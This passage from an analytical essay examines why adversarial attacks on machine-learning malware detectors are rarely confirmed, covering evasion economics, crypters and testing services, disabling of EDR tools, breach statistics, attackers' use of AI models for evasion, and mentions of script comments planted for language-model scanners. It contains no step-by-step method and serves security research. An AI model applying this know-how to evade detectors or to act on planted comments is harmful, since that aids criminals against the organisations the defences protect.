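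The number of published cases is a poor guide to how common this threat is compared with attacks on older detectors. Anyone who opens the GuardBreaker script can read the comment and guess its purpose, but it is harder to recognise why bytes were added to a program when the aim was to lower a classifier's score. If researchers recognised 90 percent of the readable attempts they came across but only 1 percent of the altered files, ten published cases of each would represent about 11 readable attempts and 1,000 altered files.

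The same caution applies to the apparent growth between 2025 and 2026. Attackers have certainly copied one another, as the nine scripts with the FRUITSHELL comment show, but companies such as Koi and Cisco Talos have also built tools that look for this kind of text. These tools will find examples that nobody would have noticed two years earlier.

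## Do criminals have cheaper ways past a detector?

An attacker can add a comment to a script for a language model to read with almost no effort. Lowering a file classifier's score takes more skill and time, and there is no confirmed case of a criminal calculating how to do it. One explanation is that criminals have easier ways to get the same result.

### The argument from cost

Apruzzese and colleagues treat cybercrime as a business, in which a rational criminal tries to evade a detector only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Security measures can make an attack more expensive, but not impossible. Criminals might ignore even a model that is easy to fool if another method gets their malware through for less.

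Raff and colleagues apply this reasoning to particular attacks. For example, someone with enough access to alter a hospital's scans so that a model misreads them could more easily change the patient's record. For malware, the easier alternative is packing, which criminals can buy ready-made. Raff and colleagues say packing works against all modern antivirus systems. That claim is too strong, because packing can also raise a file's maliciousness score, but their argument only requires packing to work often enough.

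In a July 2022 Twitter discussion, which Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Konstantin Berlin, then head of AI at the security company Sophos, wrote that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce varied attacks "with no obvious watermarks" (shared traits that give its output away), rather than calculating an adversarial example. He bet that if someone used most of the published attacks on a large scale, Sophos would block them within a few hours and force the attacker to rewrite the tool.

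This would help explain why attacks that succeed in a laboratory seldom become criminal products. A researcher can demonstrate an attack with a small set of altered files, but a criminal may need thousands. If those files all contain the same kind of addition, an analyst can write one rule that catches them all without changing the model.

Battista Biggio, a leading researcher on such attacks, answered that legitimate files also contain these changes, which would make a simple rule harder to write. He also said that his group had never tried to bypass a complete antivirus product. Apruzzese and colleagues thought the two sides had different attackers in mind. Berlin was talking about attacks at scale, while many research papers assume a subtle attacker. A spy who uses an altered file only once gives Sophos very little to base a rule on. Berlin was also betting on his own company's product,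 and he gave no figures.

Estimates of which attacks are easy can also be wrong. Raff and colleagues used their own judgement to rate each type of attack for an average company. They considered evasion realistic when the attacker has little or only partial knowledge of how the model works, but put the likelihood of poisoning at close to zero. Yet spammers repeatedly tried to poison Gmail's filter. An email provider differs from an average company because it invites millions of strangers to label its data, and spammers with hijacked accounts can add their own labels with almost no effort.

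### A worked example

Suppose a criminal can either repack a file or pay a specialist to tailor it to the model. All the figures are invented.

| | Repacking | Tailored attack on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | $50 | $5,000 |
| Chance of success | 60% | 90% |
| Cost per success | $83 | $5,556 |

The last row comes from a simple division:

cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ chance of success

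The criminal has a reason to switch only if repacking works less than about 0.9 percent of the time. Even if a vendor raised its detection of repacked files from 40 to 99 percent, repacking would still be slightly cheaper, at $5,000 per success.

The example assumes that the criminal pays the full $5,000 every time. Suppose instead that the money buys a reusable tool and that each altered file then costs another $5 to produce. After n files, the cost per success is:

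(5,000 ÷ n + 5) ÷ 0.9

This drops below $83 at 72 files, and at 1,000 files it is about $11. Berlin's bet therefore matters a great deal, because it is about how many files a criminal can use before the vendor recognises the tool. A few hours might be enough to reach 72. At their peak in 2017, the distributors of Cerber and other ransomware put out more than 1,100 different installers a day, and at that rate a criminal would get there in under two hours. But those distributors had presumably automated their repackaging too, so each new installer probably cost them far less than $50.

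The example also treats failure as free. That is nearly true for a spammer, but an intruder who sets off an alarm inside a company may lose access that took weeks to obtain. If each failure costs d dollars, the calculation becomes:

cost per success = (cost per attempt + chance of failure × d) ÷ chance of success

With the figures in the table, the two methods cost the same when d is $9,850, and the tailored attack is cheaper when d is higher. A ransomware gang hoping for a large payment could easily lose more than $9,850 through one failed attempt, but it can avoid much of that risk by checking beforehand whether a product will detect the file.

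### Crypters and testing services

Criminals can pay for a crypter to repackage their malware and for a counter-antivirus service to test it. The service runs the file through many antivirus engines and reports which ones flag it. Unlike VirusTotal, it promises not to share samples with antivirus vendors. The customer can keep repackaging the file until enough engines fail to detect it.

In May 2025, US, Dutch and Finnish authorities took down AVCheck, which the Dutch police described as one of the largest services of this kind. The Dutch police also linked its administrators to two crypter services, Cryptor.biz and Crypt.guru. According to the US Department of Justice, investigators made undercover purchases and found connections between the seized services and known ransomware groups. The takedown is good evidence of demand for testing, but it doesn't show how often customers had to evade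 a machine-learning model, because AVCheck reported verdicts from products that combine several methods.

Leaked messages show that larger gangs also did their own testing. The internal chats of Conti, a Russian-speaking ransomware gang, leaked in early 2022. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the gang budgeted thousands of dollars a month for security and antivirus products, both to check whether they detected its malware and to protect its own computers. About 200,000 messages from a second gang, Black Basta, leaked in February 2025. That April, the security company SentinelOne wrote that the messages showed members testing against several endpoint security products, including SentinelOne's. It also described a group called Nitrogen that impersonated real companies to buy licences for such products.

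A gang has good reason to do this. A service that only scans files may not include a product's cloud models or its monitoring of running programs, so the product could still catch a file on a victim's computer after it passes the scan. A licensed copy makes the test more realistic, but a gang that disconnects it from the vendor to keep the malware secret also loses the cloud models.

If a model was responsible for the original block, this kind of trial and error is a crude gradient-free attack on it, even if the criminal does not know the model exists. Criminals who repack therefore cannot be neatly separated from those who attack models. The economic explanation fits the absence of calculated attacks better than the absence of attacks on models in general.

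### How much effort a tailored attack takes

An industry contest in 2021 offers a rough check on the $5,000 in the example. Contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that seven machine-learning detectors gave each page a score below 0.1, without changing how the pages looked in a browser. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the organisers' records of the four teams that got a perfect score.

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
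|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (two Kaspersky scientists) | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| 3rd (one person) | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Research papers often measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries. The Kaspersky team won with the fewest queries, but the lone entrant finished 30 days earlier. The Kaspersky team's 42 days are calendar time and a poor measure of work, because the team chose to wait and see what others achieved, and nobody recorded how much it did before its first submission on day 31. The fourth team used by far the most queries but had automated them, so it may have spent the least human effort.

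The lone entrant's 12 days are the most useful figure, because nobody had yet set a score to beat. At an invented wage of $400 a day, they would cost $4,800, close to the $5,000 in the example. But that work covered ten pages, so each would cost $480, about six times the cost of a successful repack instead of 67 times. A real phisher would not have the exact scores that the contest gave every entrant, so the work would cost more. But a phisher who found a working method could probably apply it to more pages for very little money.

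The same organisers ran a malware contest in 2020. Teams first submitted detectors, which had to catch at least 90 percent of malware with no more than 1 percent false alarms. Attackers then received 50 malicious programs to disguise. The best detector combined signatures and machine learning with a layer designed to notice attackers probing it, and it stopped 77 percent of the files attackers submitted. The winning attackers got all 50 programs past every detector by hiding each program inside another file. They said that complex methods existed but simple, known ones were enough.

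This is some of the best evidence for the economic explanation, because the contestants had a strong incentive to use more sophisticated methods and the simple one still won. It also shows that the easier method can be the more effective one. But the contest's detectors judged files, and a commercial product would have had another chance to catch the malware when it ran.

### Facebook's four layers

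The 90 percent success rate in the worked example is generous for another reason. A tailored attack may fool the model 90 percent of the time and still fail against the rest of the product. Facebook's defences against spam, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe in detail, have four layers:

1. Automation: is a script or bot performing the action?
2. Access: did the account or login come from a legitimate source?
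3. Activity: does the account behave like an ordinary user's, for example in how fast it posts?
4. Application: does the content itself break the rules?

Researchers usually attack the classifiers in the fourth layer. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the first three layers independently lets through half of a spammer's posts. A spammer who fooled the content classifier every time would still get only one post in eight onto the site.

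The layers also make it harder for attackers to learn from failure. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and Facebook may respond differently to the same post at different times. The first layer can stop an attacker from sending the rapid series of queries that a gradient-free attack needs. A spammer could imitate an ordinary user and post slowly, but each spam post earns so little that this would rarely be profitable. Someone spreading a few pieces of propaganda might value each post enough to justify the effort, so this part of the argument applies mainly to people who want to make money.

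### Switching the detector off or avoiding it

Fooling a detector matters less to an intruder who can disable it. Ransomware groups use tools built to shut down EDR software, and one group, RansomHub, supplied its affiliates with its own tool. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, recorded attackers disabling or modifying security tools in 10.2 percent of the intrusions it examined in 2025, according to its annual report, *M-Trends 2026*. The figure was 16.5 percent for a broader category that also covers changes to firewalls and logging.

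Disabling tools can defeat every layer of a product at once, including its models. But the tool has to run before the product stops it, so its operators may still need to evade detection first. In August 2025 Sophos described several ransomware groups using versions of one such tool that a commercial service had packed. Gangs that do this pay for evasion as well as for the disabling tool.

Mandiant's other figures complicate the picture of packing as the standard solution:

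| Technique recorded | Share of 2025 intrusions |
|---|---|
| Obfuscated files or information (all kinds) | 27.2% |
| Disabling or modifying security tools | 10.2% |
| Signing code with a certificate | 8.3% |
| Software packing | 4.4% |
| Padding a file with extra data | 0.2% |

Investigators recorded interference with security tools more than twice as often as packing. Some packing probably went unrecorded, since investigators trying to remove an intruder from a network may have no reason to study how each file was built. Padding has the smallest figure, 0.2 percent, but it is the most interesting because padding is one way to add the harmless-looking content that Microsoft described in 2019. The percentages in Mandiant's tables rise in steps of about 0.24, which suggests roughly 400 intrusions, so 0.2 percent is probably a single case. Attackers also pad files for reasons unrelated to models,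 such as making them too large for some scanners.

Intruders can also work where there is no detector. Mandiant describes a China-linked espionage group that installed a backdoor called BRICKSTORM on network appliances that cannot run EDR software. In ransomware cases, its investigators found legitimate and commercially available tools much more often than malware. The intruders archived files and managed remote computers with ordinary programs, which are less likely to look malicious.

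### How intruders get in

Figures on how intrusions begin are the most common evidence for the economic explanation. The main source is Verizon's Data Breach Investigations Report. Its 2026 edition draws on more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to Security Point Break's *The 5 Biggest Shifts in Verizon’s 2026 DBIR* (2026). The breaches happened between November 2024 and October 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that 31 percent of them began with attackers exploiting a software flaw, up from 20 percent a year earlier. The share that began with stolen or misused credentials fell from 22 to 13 percent.

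Part of that fall reflects a change in Verizon's method, as Security Point Break notes. The 13 percent also covers only breaches in which credential abuse was the first recorded step. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39 percent of breaches, according to Passwork, a company that sells password management software. Exploits also come first in Mandiant's separate data, with stolen credentials well behind.

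| Way in | Mandiant, 2025 intrusions |
|---|---|
| Software exploit | 32% |
| Voice phishing | 11% |
| Access from an earlier intruder | 10% |
| Stolen credentials | 9% (16% in 2024) |
| Compromised website | 8% |
| Email phishing | 6% (14% in 2024) |

An attacker who logs in with a real password does not have to get a malicious attachment past an email filter or a file classifier. Unpatched software is another easy way in. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws that the US government lists as known to be exploited by attackers, and the median time to a full fix was 43 days.

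Email filters are one of the oldest uses of machine learning in security, and Mandiant's figure for email phishing fell from 22 percent in 2022 to 6 percent in 2025. *M-Trends 2026*, a summary by the head of Mandiant's consulting business (Kutscher, 2026), attributes the decline to attackers telephoning people instead because automated controls had improved. If this is right, criminals responded to better filters more by switching to the telephone than by learning to defeat the models. Mandiant also redrew its phishing categories for 2025, so some of the latest drop may come from the new definitions.

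CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) states that 82 percent of the company's detections in 2025 were "malware-free". eSecurity Planet's *Crowdstrike 2026 Global Threat Report* explains that attackers were working through legitimate systems and trusted access. The figure leaves out attacks that CrowdStrike missed, so if malware fooled a file classifier and went unnoticed, the malware-free share would look larger. A "malware-free" detection could also still involve a model, since EDR software may use learned models to judge how a legitimate program or account behaves.

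Buying access from another criminal does not remove the cost of evasion either. The ransomware gang may never have to get past the first detector, but its supplier does. Earlier intruders provided the way in for 30 percent of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated, twice the share in 2024. Many of them specialise in breaking into large numbers of organisations and passing the access on. In 2025 the median time before the second group took over was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022, according to Kutscher. A supplier can spread the cost of a reusable tool over hundreds of victims, as in the second version of the worked example. Suppliers and crypter operators are therefore more likely than the gangs to find attacks on a model worth paying for.

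### Where criminals do attack the model

Statistics on cheap alternatives show that criminals have other options, but not that they avoid attacking models because of the cost. A better test is to look at cases where attacking the model is cheap or where the model is hard to bypass. If cost is the main consideration, attacks on models should be more common in those cases.

Recorded attacks broadly fit the expectation that criminals attack a model when doing so is cheap, or when the model is hard to avoid and the payoff is large. Attackers blur logos on phishing pages, cast false votes on spam and write comments aimed at language models, all of which cost very little. Identity checks are the clearest example of a model that is hard to avoid, and the $77 million from the Shanghai tax fraud would have covered even a very expensive attack.

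If criminals have easier ways past a malware detector, they should rarely calculate changes to a file to fool its classifier. That would explain well why nobody has confirmed a case, but cases could also be missing because these attacks are harder to spot.

### Has AI changed the sums?

AI could lower the cost of a tailored attack, but it also makes the alternatives cheaper, so the criminal's choice depends on which cost falls by a larger proportion. In the worked example, cutting the price of the tailored attack from $5,000 to $500 reduces its cost per success to $556. The criminal would then switch to it if repacking worked less than 9 percent of the time, up from 0.9 percent. But if AI also cuts the price of repacking from $50 to $5, the threshold returns to 0.9 percent.

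Berlin's argument suggests that it could help the tailored attack more. He thought the expensive part was the engineering needed to produce varied files, and language models are good at writing many versions of a program. In 2025 Kyle Avery, a researcher at the security company Outflank, reported that he had trained an open model to write malware that evaded Microsoft Defender for Endpoint around 8 percent of the time. The training cost about $1,500, not counting about three months of his own time. An attacker with a copy of the product to test on would need 12 or 13 attempts on average to get a file that worked.

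#### What the threat reports describe

The largest dataset on criminals' use of AI comes from Anthropic. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to ATT&CK techniques.

| Purpose | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Any kind of defence evasion | 84.4% |
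| Developing malware | 67% |
| Obfuscating files or information | 64.7% |
| Impairing defences | 54.9% |
| Moving through a victim's network | 6.5% |

Evading detection is one of the main reasons attackers turn to AI. The figures describe what people used the model for, but not how often the resulting malware got past a product. They also cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and had enough detail about, so they would miss more careful attackers, who might run a model on their own computers.

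Verizon examined Anthropic's data on 793 such actors for its own report. theCUBE Research writes that most of the AI-assisted malware work followed well-known techniques with many public examples, and that fewer than 2.5 percent of observations involved less common ones. Devdiscourse's *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* quotes Verizon's conclusion that AI was mainly "automating and scaling techniques defenders already know how to detect".

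This supports the view that attackers are using AI for familiar methods, but it cannot rule out ML-specific evasion, which would probably be labelled ordinary obfuscation under ATT&CK. Anthropic could tell the two apart by counting how many of the conversations mention a model, a score or a particular product's classifier.

Other companies' reports describe similar behaviour:

- Google has found malware that contacts a language model while it runs. Kutscher names two families, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, and says they do so to evade detection. PROMPTFLUX asks the model to rewrite its code, which would help against signatures as well as classifiers, and it was still experimental when Google described it in November 2025.
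- Microsoft reported in September 2025 that it had blocked a phishing campaign whose attachment contained code that an AI model had probably helped to disguise. The code was unusually wordy and complicated, and Microsoft pointed out that such traits can help a detector. They are an example of the watermarks that Berlin had in mind.
- OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that attackers were adding AI to "old playbooks" to work faster, and that its models had not given them new offensive abilities.

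None of these reports describes a criminal using AI to calculate an attack on a security product's model. All four companies sell AI models, so they have an interest in describing the harm as limited. But Anthropic also reported that the share of its banned accounts it rated as medium risk or higher rose from about 33 to 56 percent between the first and second halves of the study. CrowdStrike counted 89 percent more attacks by adversaries who use AI in 2025, but that figure does not measure what the AI contributed.

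#### Breaches and newer models

AI had not yet changed how most breaches happened in 2025. Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from human and systemic failures. Verizon's 31 percent covers all breaches that began with a software flaw, no matter who or what found it, though some coverage of the report gave a different impression. The Devdiscourse story, for example, attributed the rise in exploited flaws to AI-detected vulnerabilities. Help Net Security points out that the data predate the rapid growth in AI-assisted searches for flaws, and Verizon (2026) warns that they also predate the latest frontier models.

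Newer models may help attackers most by taking over the trial and error. Of the attackers' accounts in Anthropic's data, 80 percent were already misusing its coding assistant, Claude Code, which can act as well as advise. An attacker could give such a tool a copy of a security product and have it keep changing a file until the product stops blocking it. Avery's experiment automated much of this process. The attacker could end up with a file fitted closely to one product's model without knowing anything about machine learning.

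## Could successful attacks be going unseen?

There would be few public reports of criminals attacking malware detectors' models if they rarely did so because repacking takes less effort, but there would be just as few if they did so often and nobody noticed. A detector raises an alert when it judges something harmful, so an attacker who fools every part of it leaves no alert for an analyst to investigate.

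The lack of alerts cannot by itself show that successful attacks are going unseen, because there would also be no alerts if no such attacks were happening. But people also learn of attacks in other ways. Victims find ransom notes, a second product flags the same file, and vendors rescan old files with newer models. The useful evidence is how often people find missed attacks in these ways, and whether anyone then works out why the model missed them.

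### From attack to record

An attack on a model enters the public record only if someone notices it, recognises the model as its target and publishes the finding:

expected records = N × d × a × p

N is the number of attacks, d is the chance that someone notices a given attack, a is the chance that they recognise it as aimed at the model, and p is the chance that they publish. (Earlier, p stood for the share of inputs that are adversarial.) The similar calculation for ATLAS used the same rate for every step, so it didn't show how much the rates may differ.

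Suppose that d is 0.3, a is 0.05 and p is 0.1, all invented values. Then 0.15 percent of attacks would reach the record, so ten thousand attacks would produce 15 records on average.

Actual counts vary around the average. If attacks come to light independently of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k records with an average of λ is:

P(k) = e^(−λ) × λ^k ÷ k!

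The chance of three or fewer records is about 93 percent when the average is 1.5, as it would be for a thousand attacks, and about 0.02 percent when it is 15, as it would be for ten thousand. ATLAS has three relevant incidents, which would be consistent with a thousand attacks but would almost rule out ten thousand.

This result does not hold if a is smaller. If analysts recognise one attack in 200 instead of one in 20, ten thousand attacks again produce 1.5 records. The table keeps d at 0.3 and gives the number of attacks above which the chance of three or fewer records would be less than 5 percent.

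| Recognised (a) | Published (p) | Limit on the number of attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about 100 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | about 520 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | about 5,200 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | about 52,000 |
| 0.005 | 0.01 | about 520,000 |

Raising d from 0.3 to its maximum of 1 would lower each limit by a factor of only 3.3. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on a and p, and nobody has measured either. The value of p depends largely on whether vendors disclose what they find.

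The assumption of independence also makes the limits too strict. If one crypter produced all ten thousand files, an analyst who misread the first might misread the rest too, so a short record would be less surprising than 0.02 percent suggests.

### Files that every engine misses at first

Some of the best evidence on delayed detection comes from *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal* (van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), which tracked 209.6 million files that first appeared between December 2020 and December 2021. About 600,000 of them, or 0.3 percent, had no detections on the first scan but later had at least four. The median delay was seven days and the mean was 23.8, so some files took far longer than a week.

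The researchers consider the 0.3 percent figure conservative. They had only one report for 82 percent of the files, and a single scan cannot show that an engine has changed its verdict.

They also looked for malware that engines were still missing. They grouped files with similar structures and picked out the undetected members of groups in which at least half the files had four or more detections. This produced 190,000 files that were probably malicious. In one group of 13,172 Android apps, for example, all but five had at least one detection. The method can't find new malware that doesn't resemble files already detected.

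*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) uses such misses to test malware classifiers. Its "challenge set" contains 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 products on VirusTotal detected at first. On a rescan at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each file.

The researchers' own classifier, trained on 2.6 million other files, also did poorly on the challenge files. Its score, which would be 1 if it ranked every malicious file above every harmless one, was 0.997 on the ordinary test files but 0.57 on the challenge files mixed with harmless ones. Part of that drop occurred because malicious files were rarer in the challenge test, which lowers the score. But the classifier scored 0.90 on malware from families absent from its training data, in a test where malicious files were rarer still. The challenge files are therefore unusually hard for a learned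 model.

The files were not necessarily designed to fool a model. About 70 products all missed each file, and those products use signatures and hand-written rules as well as machine learning. New or freshly repacked code would be a simpler explanation than an attack on one product's classifier. Such an attack would more often produce a file that one product misses and others flag, although a change that fools one model sometimes fools others too.

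A lasting evasion could also go unseen in the dataset, because Joyce and colleagues label a file benign if no product flags it on the later scan. Malware that permanently evaded every product would therefore enter the training data as benign, and a model could learn from it to let similar files through. *MALET & Katalina* (2026), which covers malware for Apple computers, looks for other signs that software is trustworthy before treating a file as benign, because some undetected files had later been linked to malicious behaviour.

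### Emails and intruders discovered later

Email providers can search for malicious mail they missed. Microsoft has described taking a digital fingerprint of each attachment and another of its active content. When it later judges a file to be malicious, it searches past mail for copies it let through. It also keeps scanning attachments for seven days after delivery and can remove them from inboxes.

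Microsoft (2026) describes these late removals as an increasingly important backstop. In Microsoft's own benchmark, its tool made 70.8 percent of the removals of malicious messages from inboxes, and other vendors' add-on products made the rest. Proofpoint, a competitor, reports that customers whose email went through Microsoft's filter before Proofpoint's saw a median of 408 advanced threats delivered per 1,000 users. The median threat had been in Microsoft's system for 41.7 minutes before Proofpoint judged it malicious.

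Both companies have products to sell, and they count different things. Neither figure gives d, because each includes only messages that some product eventually recognised. A phishing email that fooled both companies' products would not appear in either count.

The nearest equivalent for break-ins is dwell time, the period between an intruder's arrival and discovery. Mandiant's median rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases involving North Korean IT workers. THISDAY's *Sophos Report* (2026) gives a median of three days for Sophos's cases, partly because responses are faster where specialists monitor a customer's network. The two companies have different clients, so their figures could both be right.

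Dwell times cover only intruders who were found. But they also affect a, because evidence of the model's verdict may not last until the intruder is found. The BRICKSTORM backdoor stayed in networks for nearly 400 days, while Mandiant describes 90 days as a standard log retention period. An investigator who arrives after a year may be unable to establish how the intruder got in, let alone what score a detector gave the first malicious file. In Sophos's cases, the number of logs missing because of retention problems doubled in a year, mostly because of firewalls.

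### Tracing an altered input to its method

Someone who finds a missed input must still work out whether it was an attack on the model. Since about 2020, researchers in a small field called reverse engineering of deceptions have tried to work backwards from an altered input to the method used to alter it.

In *Adversarial Attack Attribution* (2021), Dotter, Xie and colleagues at MITRE altered small images with three well-known attack methods, using three neural networks, then trained another network to identify the method from the altered image. In one set of tests on colour photographs, this network was right 70 to 78 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. It also often identified which network the attack had used, but sometimes failed to recover the attack's settings.

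The MITRE experiment uses only images already known to be adversarial, and the classifier assigns each one to an attack method it was trained on. It cannot label an image as ordinary or as the product of an unknown method, the two results that an analyst examining a file the product missed would need most.

Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, tested clean photographs as well as attacked ones. Attacks disturb the usual relationships between neighbouring pixels. By comparing those pixels, they could generally tell two gradient-based attack methods from each other and from clean photographs. The classifier wrongly labelled about 6 percent of the clean photographs as altered.

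That error rate would produce about 540 false alarms on the 9,174 uncertain pages in the 2022 phishing log. If ten of the pages were calculated attacks, an analyst would have to pick them out from among the false alarms. Screenshots differ from photographs, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

A calculated change may also carry traces of the model that the attacker used to calculate it. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) explores how to infer properties of that model, such as its type of architecture. If a criminal calculated a change on a stand-in model and then used it against a commercial product, the traces would come from the stand-in. A match with a well-known research model would still be good evidence that the criminal had calculated the change.

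#### Several attackers, one attack

Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, prove a limit on what can be inferred about an attacker from an observed attack. They describe an attacker by what the attacker knows about the model, which changes the attacker can make, and what the attacker wants. For a linear model, which adds up weighted features, they show that whatever two of these are assumed to be, some value of the third makes the observed attack the attacker's best choice.

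When malware is padded with harmless text, an analyst cannot tell from the file alone whether the padding was ML-specific evasion. The same file could come from an attacker who studied the model and found that extra text lowers the score more than any other change, or from one who knows nothing about the model and owns a crypter that can only add text.

In their experiments, Choi and colleagues could reproduce an attacker's behaviour almost perfectly without recovering the attacker's real characteristics. They scored recovery on a scale where 0 is no better than the starting guess and 1 is perfect. In a test with 16 features, they scored 0.07 for recovering what the attacker could do and 0.30 for what the attacker wanted. With slightly more complex models, the scores rose to 0.99 and 1.00, because the best change varied from one input to the next. Commercial classifiers are more complex still,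 so the proof does not rule out recovering the characteristics of their attackers.

But the method requires a set of known attacks, the unaltered version of each input and an assumption about the general form of the attacker. A vendor might have the unaltered version if it had caught earlier files from the same malware family, but it would still have to suspect an attack on the model before using the method.

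Most of this work used images, and deliberate changes to malware are harder to tell from what a packer leaves behind.

### Do responders ask why the model missed a file?

Incident responders are best placed to notice that a detector failed, because they arrive after the failure. There appears to be no public survey of whether they investigate the model's role in it, but their publications suggest that they seldom do.

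Sophos (2026) traced 67 percent of root causes in 661 cases to identity problems and found multi-factor authentication missing where it mattered in 59 percent of the cases. A customer can learn from findings like these how the intruder got in and which safeguard to add. Knowing that a classifier scored a file 0.62 against a threshold of 0.90 would not help the customer remove the intruder or close the entry point.

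An outside responder may also be unable to tell whether an attack succeeded. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) sort investigations of AI systems by what the investigator can access. An outside response team typically sees only the system's inputs and outputs, while the model's owner can examine its weights and training data and reach much firmer conclusions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call the methods and tools for these investigations immature, and warn that a provider's unannounced updates can make a past result impossible to reproduce.

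Their main example is a financial firm's AI assistant, but anyone investigating an antivirus product would recognize the problem. If a responder submits a file a month after the product missed it, the verdict comes from the current product, which may have been updated since then to detect that file. Only the vendor could rerun the old model, and only if it had kept a copy.

The vendor has a better reason to investigate, since it wants to catch the next file. But it can usually add a signature or retrain the model without finding out why the old one failed. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, defences designed against a guessed attacker achieved about 90 to 100 percent of the improvement possible with knowledge of the real attacker. A vendor could therefore fix a weakness without ever learning whether anyone had deliberately exploited it.

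The number of misses also discourages close study. In the discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues reproduce, Berlin, then at Sophos, noted that many common attacks already got past detection and asked "why prioritize this one?" The 600,000 files that VirusTotal's engines missed at first come to about 1,640 a day. If each took an hour to diagnose, diagnosing them all would take about 205 people working eight hours every day of the year.

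All this suggests that a is low, but doesn't show how low. A vendor could estimate a by having its testers make a few hundred ML-specific evasions, mixing them into the queue of missed files and counting how many its analysts recognised. The phishing-log study included no such check, and its sample left out pages that the detector had confidently allowed.

### What should have leaked by now

A strong objection to the idea that such attacks are widespread and unseen is that malware leaves evidence even after it has worked. Victims notice the damage, security companies collect the files, and criminals' own messages and tools sometimes become public.

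Ransomware is the clearest case because the victim learns of the attack from the ransom note, so d is close to 1 even if the malware evaded the detector. Investigators then have a reason to search the network for whatever ran on it.

Files used on a large scale also tend to reach analysts quickly. VirusTotal received about a million new files a day in late 2021. Van Liebergen and colleagues compared its files with one security company's records from tens of millions of customers' computers. Among new files that appeared in both datasets and had at least one detection, the median file reached VirusTotal 4.4 hours after it appeared on a customer's machine.

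VirusTotal's coverage is incomplete. The company had detected 11.9 million malicious files that were missing from that year's VirusTotal feed, and a check of a million of them found that 89 percent had never been on VirusTotal at all. But the company knew about those files, so their absence from VirusTotal does not mean that nobody could have studied them.

A criminal who attacks in high volume is also more likely to end up in the public record. With the invented values used above, each attack has a 0.15 percent chance of being recorded there. After 2,000 independent attacks, the chance of at least one record is about 95 percent. If each file counted as one attack, the ransomware distributors of 2017, with their 1,100 installers a day, would have passed 2,000 attacks in two days. A spy who used five files would have a less than 1 percent chance of leaving any public record.

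This calculation is too favourable to the objection, because files from the same tool are not independent. If the first analyst mistakes the added bytes for ordinary padding, a thousand more files with the same padding may not change anyone's mind. Collecting more samples therefore raises d a great deal but may barely raise a.

Leaked messages avoid this difficulty because they can reveal what the criminals were trying to do. The published accounts of the Conti and Black Basta chats describe gangs testing malware against security products, but show no sign of anyone calculating an attack on a model. If large gangs had relied on such attacks, their members would have had to discuss buying, testing and repairing the tools. The lack of such discussion in those accounts is better evidence against such attacks than a lack of strange files, because an analyst can more easily misread a file than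 a message ordering a tool that beats a vendor's model.

This evidence still comes from two gangs, and a gang might hire a crypter's operator or buy from a seller of access without knowing how the files get past a detector. The journalists and researchers who read the leaks were also looking mainly for names, victims and money, so they could have overlooked a technical remark.

The objection therefore has different force for different attacks.

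| Type of attack | How it comes to light | Material for analysts | Force of the objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass ransomware | Ransom notes | Many files, some leaked chats | Strong |
| Mass phishing and spam | Reports from recipients | Many messages and pages | Strong for noticing, weaker for motive |
| Ransomware tailored to one company | Ransom note | Few files, which the intruder may delete | Moderate |
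| Break-ins by sellers of access | Sometimes only when the buyer acts | Varies | Moderate |
| Espionage | Often months later, perhaps never | Few files, incomplete logs | Weak |

If calculated attacks on models had become a standard tool of mass crime, at least one leaked conversation or captured program would very likely have revealed them. A few skilled suppliers could still be using them occasionally, and criminals could be widely using cruder changes that analysts classify as ordinary obfuscation.

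A state agency's attack could more easily go unseen, because the agency can develop it for a single target, use it once and never advertise it. Some of these attacks are discovered, as GuardBreaker was in Ukraine, but that one relied on a readable comment.

But long dwell times are only weak evidence that spies are fooling models. Mandiant (2026) links the recent rise in dwell times to intruders who stay on network-edge equipment that typically lacks standard monitoring, such as VPN devices. BRICKSTORM's operators could remain on such equipment for more than a year without needing to fool a machine-learning detector there.

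## Do vendors keep such attacks quiet?

A vendor can detect and understand an attack on its model without disclosing it. Vendors have good reasons to stay silent, and few rules require them to report these attacks. But they can only hide attacks they have recognised, and surveys suggest that many organisations never look for such attacks.

### Reasons to stay silent and reasons to publish

A vendor that admits a bypass may lose customers, especially if it sells its product on the strength of the model. Publishing the details may also help others copy the attack. SecurityWeek reported that Skylight Cyber's researchers withheld some details to prevent abuse when they announced their Cylance bypass in July 2019. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, wrote in *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) that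 even unsophisticated attackers could use the method, because they only had to append text to a file.

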